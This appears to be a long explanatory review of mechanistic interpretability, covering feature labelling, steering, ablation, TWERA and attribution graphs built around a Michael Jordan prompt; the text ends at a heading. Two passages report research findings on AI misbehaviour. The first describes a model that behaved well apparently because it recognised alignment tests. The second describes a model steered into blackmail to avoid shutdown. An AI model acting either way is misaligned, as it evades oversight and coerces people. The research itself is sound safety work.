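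Google DeepMind's team, which had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, announced a similar change of direction in December 2025. It still regards near-complete reverse engineering as far out of reach, citing self-repair, superposition and the persistent approximation error of learned features. The team proposes to judge interpretability research by whether it helps with concrete tasks. Its main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that had behaved perfectly in the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Without needing an end-to-end explanation of the model, researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, and it then misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

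AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes the field's lack of results to a flawed basic assumption. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues against settling for partial methods because we can't tell when a fix will fail unless we know why it works, and future models may differ a great deal from present ones. It compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, when a proper debugger would reveal several wrong assumptions at once. The paper acknowledges that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest available tests, and proposes using weaker tests for now and making them stricter over time.

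By this measure, there has been some progress. The IOI circuit of 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLP layers unexplained. The essay reports that its author's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a somewhat stricter test of sufficiency. The group did this by training new models with very few connections. Such models are easier to explain, but the technique doesn't yet explain the models people already use, and the author's expectation that it will extend to them is a guess.

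A commenter on the essay argues that being certain of an explanation requires knowing the whole network, because some other structure in it could invalidate the explanation. Even a strong but fallible argument is hard to construct in practice, because of self-repair and heads that push against the right answer.

The pragmatic position has critics. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that a focus on impact steers people away from important science, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their work around its applications. The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. *Assessing Skeptical Views of Interpretability Research* disputes the premise that understanding models hasn't had practical benefits, and cites the discovery of induction heads,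 which led to better designs for another type of language model.

Each camp accepts part of the other's position. Google DeepMind's team calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and does not want it to stop, while the essay defending the ambitious approach concedes that full understanding may be impossible. They mainly disagree about whether a better score on a strict test is progress in itself. The pragmatic argument is convincing as advice on how to spend a limited research budget, but it does not make a partial explanation more complete.

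Google DeepMind's team also accepts understanding as a goal if it leads to predictions that can fail, such as what is the smallest change to a prompt that will alter the model's behaviour. An explanation of the Jordan prompt could meet that standard by predicting that replacing "Michael Jordan" with "Babe Ruth" changes the answer to "baseball", but anyone who knows a little about sport could make the same prediction without looking inside the model.

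## What does studying one feature reveal, and what does it miss?

Looking inside the model is useful when it lets researchers make predictions they couldn't make from knowing about sport, such as which feature they have to switch off to change the answer from "basketball". To do that, they need to know what individual features do. They work this out from the texts that activate a feature, the tokens it promotes, and the effects of changing its strength. Each kind of evidence can mislead, and even accurate evidence describes only one feature at a time.

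### From examples to a label

Researchers usually start by listing the texts on which a feature is most active. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One feature's strongest activations were nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. To examine weaker activations too, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fit the text for about 1,000 of the feature's activations, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean fit). The strong activations scored high. Some weaker ones were on mentions of similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

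*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the texts on which this feature is active have nothing to do with the bridge, so its name gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues point out that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. This is a fair defence of the label for texts about the bridge, but not for prompts where a feature is only weakly active and still matters. For example, the Jordan graph contains a feature that is most active on the word "synergy", which suggests the wrong role for it in that graph.

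Examples also show only what is present when a feature is active, not whether it is active every time the concept comes up, which Templeton and colleagues found much harder to measure. As a basic check, they ran the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features in each language.

A second description comes from applying direct logit attribution to a single feature. If a is the feature's activation, d its direction and u a token's vector in the unembedding matrix, the feature directly adds

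a × (d · u)

to the token's logit, apart from rescaling. Sorting the vocabulary by d · u gives the tokens the feature promotes. For a feature near the end of the model, this list often says plainly what the feature does. An early feature has most of its effect through later layers, and the list leaves all of that out.

People can't label millions of features by hand. In automated labelling, a language model reads the examples and writes a description. Researchers then check whether a model can predict the feature's activations on new text from the description alone. By this test, Templeton and colleagues found 100 random features much easier to interpret than 100 random neurons. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels for their graphs, but found labels written by people more reliable.

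A label based only on examples can predict when a feature is active and still be wrong about its effect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) argues that a description has to cover both when a feature is active and what it does to the output, and proposes ways to generate labels from the feature's effect on the output that take little compute. *SAEExplainer* (2026) scores these separately. For the input score, a language model writes five texts that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not, and the label passes if average activation is higher on the first five. For the output score, a judge sees the effects of amplifying this feature and two random ones, and has to identify which effect comes from this feature.

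The input test can accept a label that is too broad. If a feature is active only on basketball, the label "sport" would probably still pass, because some of the five texts about sport are likely to mention basketball. Anyone who relied on that label to explain the Jordan prompt would miss the difference between basketball and baseball.

### Changing a feature's strength

Interventions can show whether the model uses a feature. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on divisions by zero and several other coding errors. These observations show only that bugs activate the feature. Steering it upwards on correct code made the model predict an error message. Steering it downwards on faulty code made the model predict the output that the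 code would have produced without the bug.

*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found that most features from standard sparse autoencoders had no causal effect on the models it studied. A sparse autoencoder is trained only to rebuild a model's activations, so it can learn features that the model's later layers don't use.

Steering also has a weakness as evidence about a particular prompt, because it shows what a feature can do at a strength the researcher chooses. When Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its highest activation in their data, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Ablation gives more direct evidence about a single completion, because it removes only what the feature contributed there.

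### Kobe Bryant and Sacramento

The same team used ablation to study a factual prompt that needs several steps: "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Claude 3 Sonnet correctly continued with "Sacramento". Templeton and colleagues ablated every active feature in the middle layer, one at a time, and measured how far "Sacramento" fell relative to "Albany", the most likely wrong capital. The five features with the largest effects were for:

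1. Kobe Bryant
2. California
3. capitals
4. Los Angeles
5. the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team

They also computed a faster estimate, called attribution. Let g be the gradient of the score difference between "Sacramento" and "Albany", which gives the change in that difference for a small push to the residual stream in any direction. The attribution of a feature with activation a and direction d is

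a × (g · d).

One backward calculation through the model gives g for every feature at once, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each feature at each position. However, attribution treats the rest of the model as linear. On the prompts Templeton and colleagues studied this way, attribution and ablation had a correlation of 0.8. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) warn in *Matryoshka Attribution* that gradient methods can be an unreliable substitute for real interventions, so it matters that Templeton and colleagues also ran the ablations.

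Listing the most active features would have missed most of the important ones. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation across the prompt, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attributions.

As a control, the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, and the model answered "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalries and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, so the model wasn't just using every feature associated with Bryant.

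The experiment did not trace a chain of steps from Bryant to his team, the Lakers, and then to Los Angeles, California and the state's capital, Sacramento. All five features come from the same layer, where none of them can act on another. They are ranked by the size of their effect on the answer, which doesn't show when the model computed each one or from what. An earlier layer might have derived California directly from Bryant, with the Lakers feature contributing by a separate route. The experiment also didn't establish how the later layers turned "California" and "capital" into "Sacramento".

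Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". When they chose other wrong answers, the top features included vaguer ones for trivia questions or geography, which they suspect make the model name a city at all. On some other prompts, the method mostly found features that restated the input or the output. They suspect the interesting steps in those cases happened in layers before or after the one they examined.

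### Two features for green

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, used a much simpler question to show that two features can have nearly the same description but different effects. The model had to answer "What is the color of grass?" in one word. Two of the active features, which the researchers call A and B, came from a cross-layer transcoder, a kind of transcoder whose features read at one layer and can write to all later ones. Both features were active on the same token of the prompt, in similar middle layers, and both promoted tokens for "green". Passages of computer code about the colour green activated both most strongly.

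Inhibiting B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red". Inhibiting A left it unchanged.

The researchers then looked at which later features A and B tend to act on. Feature A mainly connected to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours, such as 00FF00 for pure green. One of these features predicted the next digits of a code. Feature B connected to features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that makes the model output "green".

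If this explanation is right, inhibiting A should affect the answer when the question is about hex codes. The researchers tested this by asking "What is the hex value of green?", and negative steering of A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. The experiment is small but convincing, because the researchers used the connections to find a new prompt on which an apparently useless feature would matter. It also shows why a feature can be active and correctly labelled "green" without affecting an answer of "Green".

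Goel and colleagues found a similar case with the prompt "What is the color of a sapphire?" Of three features that looked as though they might be about blue, only one was consistently about naming that colour. Inhibiting it changed the answer from "blue" to "red", while inhibiting either of the others did not change the answer. One of those was a general colour feature, and the other represented red, green and blue as a group, as in the RGB system for screen colours.

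To see whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group had similar descriptions, but only one changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt when inhibited. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one. The researchers varied the information it received, and repeated each ranking with the features in different orders, placing the right one in every position twice. The score is

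(rank given to the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1),

so 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score | Equivalent place among four candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 | 2.37 |
| Examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 | 2.34 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 | 2.14 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.07 |

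With examples alone, Opus 4.7 did little better than chance, partly because the researchers deliberately chose features that looked alike. Adding promoted tokens barely helped, and adding downstream features helped about seven times as much. Even with all the information, Opus 4.7 ranked the right feature about second out of four on average. The test also used only ten groups, and Goel and colleagues give no margin of error. They ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The ranking test supports the claim that connections contain information that the usual descriptions lack, but it doesn't show that anyone can yet use them to pick the right feature reliably.

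They also tried the approach on several features related to desperation. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. One feature's connections suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Steering that feature upwards made the model resort to blackmail, but steering the others did not.

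### Measuring connections between features

To rank downstream features, Goel and colleagues needed to measure how strongly one feature acts on another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes an early way to do this, which splits a feature's contribution to a later feature into two factors. The first is the feature's activation, which changes with the input. The second, called the virtual weight, depends only on the weights, so researchers can calculate it once for all prompts.

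For a source feature i and a target feature j at the same position, the virtual weight is

V(i, j) = (sum of the directions that i writes before j reads) · (the direction that j reads).

If the source writes in the direction that the target reads, V is positive and the source increases the target's input. If the two directions are at right angles, V is zero. When the source has activation a(i), it adds a(i) × V(i, j) to the target's input.

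Superposition also affects the connections between features. Suppose three features have to fit in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart, and each should pass on only its own value. The weight from each feature to itself is 1, as it should be, but the weight between any two different features is −0.5 instead of 0. These unwanted connections, called interference weights, exist only because a plane can't hold three mutually perpendicular directions.

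Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained small networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. They repeated the training from a different random start and compared the weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In the simplest of these networks, discarding small weights would have removed most of the interference. This method fails in a more realistic version, where useful weights and interference weights overlap in size.

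The problem also occurs in a trained language model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer that has to complete words such as "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, while the correct token, "E", has a smaller weight. Whenever the "utions" weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. Other parts of the model outweigh this effect, so it does little damage, but anyone reading the weights would take it for the most important thing the model had learned about "IN".

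In this model, weights of every size included both helpful and harmful ones. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output hardly changed the model's loss. Filtering can make the connections easier to read, but the remaining weights still included more helpful ones than the original model had parameters.

Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that makes Anthropic's 18-layer model name a game. Many led to features with no clear relation to games. The researchers also sampled the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens and found that many of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together. Such connections may never affect what the model does.

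### TWERA

Ameisen and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the virtual weight by a measure of how the two features behave on real text. Target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA, is

TWERA(i, j) = E[a(j) × a(i)] / E[a(j)] × V(i, j),

where E is the average over many tokens. The fraction is the average activation of the source, counting each token in proportion to the target's activation. It is high if the source tends to be strongly active when the target is, and zero if they are never active together.

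Suppose the data consist of four tokens, on which a "basketball" feature has activations of 4, 2, 0 and 0. It has virtual weights to three later features:

| Target feature | Activations on the four tokens | Virtual weight | Average source activation, weighted by target | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball teams | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| Sports news | 2, 0, 0, 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
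| Tax law | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

For basketball teams, the average product is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / 4 = 3.5 and the average target activation is (3 + 1) / 4 = 1, so the fraction is 3.5. Judged by virtual weight alone, the basketball feature looks mainly about tax law. TWERA removes the tax law connection and ranks basketball teams first. For the real feature for naming games, ranking by TWERA also brought up many more sensible connections and kept the sensible ones from the old list, such as one to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

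The example also shows a weakness in TWERA, because sports news has a larger virtual weight than basketball teams but ends up below it only because of which tokens were in the data. Ameisen and colleagues found that many connections with extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values, so the method does much more than remove interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) makes the same criticism and concludes that TWERA's dependence on the data limits how reliably it can be used to read a model's weights. If the data came from a sports site instead of legal documents, the same two features could have a very different score.

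TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If a basketball feature always switches off a football feature, the two are never active together, so TWERA gives this real connection a value of zero. An explanation of "basketball" that ignored such connections could be seriously incomplete, because a feature can matter by being inactive. A connection can also have a high value without being useful. In the tiny language model, the weights with the largest effects were mostly helpful, but some were harmful.

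For the Jordan prompt, TWERA's most serious limitation is that it covers only effects within one position. The features at "Jordan" affect the final "of" through attention heads, and the formula leaves out those effects. It can describe how a basketball feature at "of" usually affects features in later layers at that position, but not how information about Jordan got there.

### One concept, many features

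Interference affects connections, but there is also a problem with the features themselves, because training a larger sparse autoencoder on the same activations gives a different set of features. The smallest one that Templeton and colleagues trained had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. This is called feature splitting, and it means that the number of features for a concept depends partly on how large an autoencoder the researchers train.

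A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. The label "American cities" would fit nearly all of its examples but wrongly imply that the feature activates for the two best-known cities. Similarly, if a feature for Michael Jordan absorbed part of a feature for basketball players, the basketball feature might not activate on the Jordan prompt. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent Jordan as a basketball player.

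Ameisen and colleagues had labelled many features as making the model say a particular word. They then wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A true feature for saying "during" should be active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them, and larger transcoders had narrower features. A feature labelled "say basketball" may similarly cover only some of the contexts in which the model says it, so finding one on the Jordan prompt would not show that the model also uses it for Magic Johnson.

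Smaller transcoders have more general features but capture less of what the model computes. Even in their largest sparse autoencoder, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London boroughs, though Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The team estimated that a sparse autoencoder would need around a billion working features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The model can still represent a missing concept by combining more general features, so the lack of a Babe Ruth feature would not mean that the model lacks information about Ruth.

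### When one feature is not enough

Splitting also makes ablation harder to interpret. Suppose "basketball" leads "football" by 2 points on the Jordan prompt, and four similar basketball features contribute 0.75 points each. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 1.25, so the answer stays the same. Removing all four puts "football" ahead by 1 point. A researcher who ablated them one at a time and only checked the answer would report that none of them mattered. This can happen without any backup switching on, because the features' contributions add up.

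Ameisen and colleagues often see this in practice, and describe individual features as partial contributors to a mechanism. They group similar features into "supernodes" and intervene on a whole group at once. Setting features to zero often has too little effect, so they steer them to negative values, sometimes several times the size of the original. On one acronym prompt, the supernode for saying the letter A contained a single feature. Setting it to minus its normal value barely affected the answer, but setting it to minus five times that value did. A finding that a feature doesn't matter therefore depends on how strong the intervention was and which other features it included. This also applies to feature A in the grass experiment, although its success on the hex question makes it unlikely that the intervention was just too weak.

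There are too many combinations of features to test, so Arora and colleagues learn a ranking of parts by trial and error. At each step, the method keeps a random number of the top-ranked parts, replaces the others with activations from a different prompt, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer. It scores parts by how well they work together, and leads the public leaderboard on a standard benchmark for locating circuits. It doesn't identify what any of the parts represent, so it can complement labels but not replace them.

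### Better labels or more connections?

Some of these failures are labelling mistakes that more careful work could correct. The clearest evidence comes from arithmetic, because researchers can run a model on every sum of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when a feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues had labelled some arithmetic features from ordinary text before doing this, and made many mistakes. One feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, but they had labelled it as meaning that the sum ends in 5. The confusion is easy to understand, because those sums do end in 5 and the examples showed the answer right after the feature became active. But the feature was not active on other sums ending in 5, such as 32 + 13.

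The sapphire question led to a similar mistake. Once Goel and colleagues saw that a feature fed into RGB codes, they noticed that its examples had been about red, green and blue all along. A better reader of the examples could have found this earlier. Running a feature on deliberately chosen prompts would help too. For a supposed basketball feature, these might include players of other sports, basketball teams, and sentences in which "basketball" comes next for reasons unrelated to a player. But there is no complete list of basketball prompts to test, as there was with the 10,000 sums.

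Splitting is only partly a labelling problem. With accurate labels for eleven San Francisco features, a researcher would know how they differ, but not whether the differences matter on a given prompt. That depends on whether they feed into the same later features. In the acronym example, three features for the word "digital" responded to different spellings and contexts, but they could count as one because they all helped the model say "D" on that prompt. *ADAG* (2026) tries to automate this kind of judgement by calculating an attribution profile for each feature, sorting the features into groups and describing each group.

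Correct feature labels don't show the path a model took to its answer. All five labels from the Kobe Bryant prompt could be correct whether the model reached "California" through the Lakers or directly from Bryant. Similarly, for the Jordan prompt, suppose a Michael Jordan feature and a basketball feature are both correctly labelled, and ablating either one lowers the logit for "basketball". The Jordan feature may act by activating the basketball feature, or each may promote the answer separately. To tell these apart, a researcher has to ablate the Jordan feature and measure the effect on the basketball feature as well as on the answer. An average over other texts, such as TWERA, can suggest which pairs to test, but it can't show which connections the model used on this prompt.

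## How is a whole prompt traced as a graph of features?

Ablating a Michael Jordan feature and measuring the effect on a basketball feature tests one connection, which a researcher must first think to test. Even a short prompt can have millions of connections between its active features. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in March 2025, calculates these connections for a single prompt and then discards the least important ones. The result is an attribution graph, in which most nodes are features and the edges show how strongly each feature affected later features and the answer.

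The method builds on *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, which started from one feature, found the earlier features that contributed most to it, and repeated the search for each of those. Ameisen and colleagues kept the basic calculation but changed the transcoder and added nodes for what it does not capture.

### A transcoder that writes to many layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) imitates all the MLP layers together. A feature that reads at one layer can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later layer.

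If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(Enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ)).

Each row of the encoder matrix Enc(ℓ) is the direction that one feature reads. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above the feature's threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. To estimate the MLP output at layer ℓ, the transcoder adds up what the features of this layer and all earlier layers write there:

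ŷ(ℓ) = Dec(1 → ℓ) · a(1) + Dec(2 → ℓ) · a(2) + … + Dec(ℓ → ℓ) · a(ℓ).

Each column of the decoder matrix Dec(k → ℓ) is the direction in which one feature of layer k writes to layer ℓ, so a feature has a separate output direction for each layer it writes to.

Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to minimise

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖Dec(i)‖ · a(i)).

The first sum runs over the layers and measures how far the estimates are from the real MLP outputs y(ℓ). The second runs over all features and penalises activity. ‖Dec(i)‖ is the combined length of feature i's output directions. Without it, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match. tanh rises quickly from zero and then levels off at 1, so a very active feature is penalised little more than a moderately active one. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and c sets how soon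 it levels off.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with between 300,000 and 10 million features for the 18-layer model that completed the Jordan prompt. About a hundred of these features are active on a typical token.

CLT features write to many layers because models write the same information at several layers. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so early information fades unless later layers write it again. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for every repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the CLT needed only Copenhagen features in layer 1. The average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may leave out steps that the original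 model takes.

### A copy that fits one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP output with the CLT's estimate and call the result the replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, and even the best version for the 18-layer model predicted the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. A graph of the replacement model could therefore explain how it completes the Jordan prompt without explaining how the original does.

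For this reason, they correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record its activations, and add to each MLP estimate the difference between the real output and the estimate. If the estimate in some direction is 4.6 and the real output is 5, they add a constant 0.4. They also hold fixed the recorded attention weights and the factors by which the model rescaled the residual stream before each layer.

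This local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original on that prompt, and therefore the 65% probability for "basketball". The corrections guarantee this match, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a straight line that approximates a curve near one point, which can match the curve exactly at that point and still be far off elsewhere.

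The benefit is that the model becomes almost entirely linear. The only nonlinear operations left are the thresholds of the features.

### What an edge measures

The graph has a node for each token of the prompt, each active feature at each position, each likely next token, and each correction. The corrections, called error nodes, have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them.

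The edge from a feature s to a later node t is

edge(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t),

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s → t) is a virtual weight. The virtual weights behind TWERA only connected features at the same position. This one also includes every route through attention heads:

w(s → t) = Σ d(s, ℓ) · J(ℓ) · e(t).

Here d(s, ℓ) is the direction that s writes to layer ℓ, e(t) is the direction that t reads, and the sum covers the layers that s writes to before t reads. The matrix J(ℓ) describes how the frozen model carries a vector from s's output at layer ℓ to t's input. At each layer, the vector can stay in the residual stream, or a head can copy it to a later position, which multiplies it by the attention weight and the head's OV matrix. Multiplying the steps along a route gives that route's effect, and J(ℓ) adds up every route except those through other features, because those have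 their own edges.

Suppose a Michael Jordan feature at "Jordan" has an activation of 2, and a basketball feature is active at the final "of". Because the features are at different positions, at least one attention head has to connect them. Suppose a single head does so, with an attention weight of 0.5 from "of" to "Jordan". Its OV matrix turns the Jordan feature's output into a vector whose dot product with the basketball feature's reading direction is 3. The virtual weight is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the edge weight is 2 × 1.5 = 3.

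This calculation takes the attention weight of 0.5 as given. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later set out to explain how such weights arise.

One backward calculation from a target gives all of its incoming edges, so the computation needed to build a graph grows with the number of active features rather than the number of pairs.

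### Why the edges add up exactly

A feature's input before the threshold is the dot product of its reading direction with the residual stream at its position:

h(t) = e(t) · x.

The vector x is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers added. In the local replacement model, each MLP output is itself a sum of what the active features write and an error constant. Each attention output is a weighted sum of vectors from other positions, with fixed weights, and those vectors are again sums of embeddings, features and errors. By working backwards like this, one can split x into terms that each begin at a single node and pass only through fixed matrices. The dot product of e(t) with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, and each of these is an edge. Therefore

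h(t) = sum of edge(s → t) over all earlier nodes s.

If the total is above the feature's threshold, it is also the feature's activation.

The attribution formula from the Kobe Bryant experiment also multiplied an activation by a linear effect, but it was only approximate because real MLP layers lay between the feature and the answer. Here, transcoder features replace those layers, so the sum is exact, but only for the local replacement model, and error nodes can make up a large part of the total.

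### A graph with four nodes

A small invented graph shows how the numbers relate to each other. It contains the Jordan feature from above, a "sport" feature with an activation of 4, a basketball feature and the logit for "basketball".

| Edge | Source activation | Virtual weight | Edge | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan → basketball feature | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Sport → basketball feature | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
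| Jordan → logit | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sport → logit | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Basketball feature → logit | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The basketball feature receives 3 + 1 = 4. If its threshold is 1.5, it activates with strength 4, which is the source activation in the last row. The logit receives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

The direct edge from Jordan to the logit understates how much Jordan matters, because Jordan also acts through the basketball feature. To count every path, Ameisen and colleagues convert the edges into shares, as in the last column. They ignore the signs of the edges and divide each one by the total at its target. Let A be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A contains the paths of one step, A² the paths of two steps, and so on. The sum over all paths is

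B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. Edges only lead forwards through the model, so the series ends with the longest path. The logit's row of B gives each node's influence on the answer:

- Jordan: 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625
- Sport: 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375
- Basketball feature: 0.5

The values for Jordan and sport sum to 1 because everything in this graph starts from them, and the basketball feature only passes on what it receives. When a graph includes several possible answers, Ameisen and colleagues average the answers' rows, weighting each by its answer's probability.

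Since all the edges are positive here, Jordan's influence is also its share of the logit. It supplies 1 point directly and 1.5 of the 2 points that come from the basketball feature, for a total of 2.5 out of 4. This no longer holds when some edges are negative. If the edge from sport to the basketball feature were −1, sport's share of the influence on that feature would still be 0.25, although it would now lower the answer's logit. A high influence therefore shows that a node matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the logit.

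Influence also doesn't predict exactly what an ablation will do. Switching off the Jordan feature lowers the basketball feature's input from 4 to 1, which is below its threshold of 1.5, so the basketball feature switches off as well. The logit falls to 1, whereas subtracting the Jordan feature's 2.5 points would have predicted 1.5.

### Pruning and grouping

Ameisen and colleagues first prune the nodes, ranking them by influence and keeping the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. They then rank the remaining edges by each edge's share multiplied by the influence of its target, and keep the top ones that account for about 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

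Both thresholds are arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and the choice greatly affects the graph's size. For one acronym prompt, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the default of 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. In the four-node example, the influences sum to 1.5, of which Jordan has 42% and the basketball feature 33%. Adding the sport node would bring the total above 80%, so the default rule removes it, even though it supplies 1.5 of the logit's 4 points. The rule is less crude in a graph with thousands of nodes, but it can still remove many weak features that matter together.

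A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers therefore inspect the features in an interactive display and combine similar ones into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. To draw an edge between two supernodes, they calculate the share of each target feature's input that comes from the source group. They then average these shares over the target group, giving more weight to features that get most of their input from outside their own group.

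Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping of features into supernodes by clustering features with similar output directions or edges, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. The supernodes are therefore a researcher's interpretation. They deliberately omit parts that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem" in a graph about addition, so they do not measure whether the simplified diagrams are sufficient to produce the answer.

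### The graph for Michael Jordan

The simplified graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has two main paths. One starts from the words "plays" and "sport". They activate features for sport and features that make the model say a sport, which raise the logits for basketball, football and other sports. The other starts from a supernode called "Michael Jordan and other celebrities". It activates features for basketball discussions, which have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

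The two paths resemble the relation heads and subject heads that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia. The negative edges to "football" extend that account, because they mean that information about Jordan also counts against a rival answer.

Some edges go directly from the "Michael Jordan" and "sport/game of" supernodes to "basketball". Here, attention heads carry a feature's output to the last position, where it raises the "basketball" logit without passing through any later feature. A head that extracts the sport from an athlete's name would create an edge like this.

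The mixed group of features at the "Jordan" position is the least tidy part of the graph. *Fact Finding* couldn't explain what happens at this step, and the graph explains little more. It identifies features that carry information about Jordan, but their labels don't explain how two name tokens lead to basketball. The layer 1 feature for the full name resembles the single-step name detectors that Google DeepMind's team failed to find in Pythia. Anthropic's model may really have such a detector, or the CLT may have compressed several steps into one.

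### Testing the two paths

The graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by steering features in the original model. A CLT feature writes to many layers, and changing its output at each of them while the model runs could count the same effect twice. To avoid this, they used constrained patching, which calculates the altered MLP outputs for a chosen range of layers in advance and holds them fixed. The MLP layers after that range run normally, but the attention weights stay frozen.

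Suppressing either the name features or the sport features affected the "basketball" logit much more than it affected the other group of features. Suppressing the features for discussions of basketball, which lie between the name and the answer, also had a large effect on the logit.

These results support the two parallel paths. Suppressing the name left the sport features mostly intact, even though they could have depended on it. The reverse test is less informative, because heads only move information forwards, so suppressing features at "sport" could not have affected the earlier "Jordan" position. With the attention weights frozen, however, the experiment could not detect whether the name influences the sport features by changing where the heads attend.

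Ameisen and colleagues add that tests of direct edges are almost bound to succeed because, with attention frozen, they measure nearly the same linear effect that was used to calculate the edge. The real test is whether a change has the predicted effects further along. On the Jordan prompt, for example, suppressing the name lowers the answer's logit. But the name also has a direct edge to the answer, so this fall doesn't show how much of the name's effect passes through the basketball features. Suppressing the basketball features themselves gives better evidence that this intermediate step matters. The researchers typically try several layer ranges and use the one with the largest effect, which makes the size of any single result hard to interpret.

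### From Dallas to Austin

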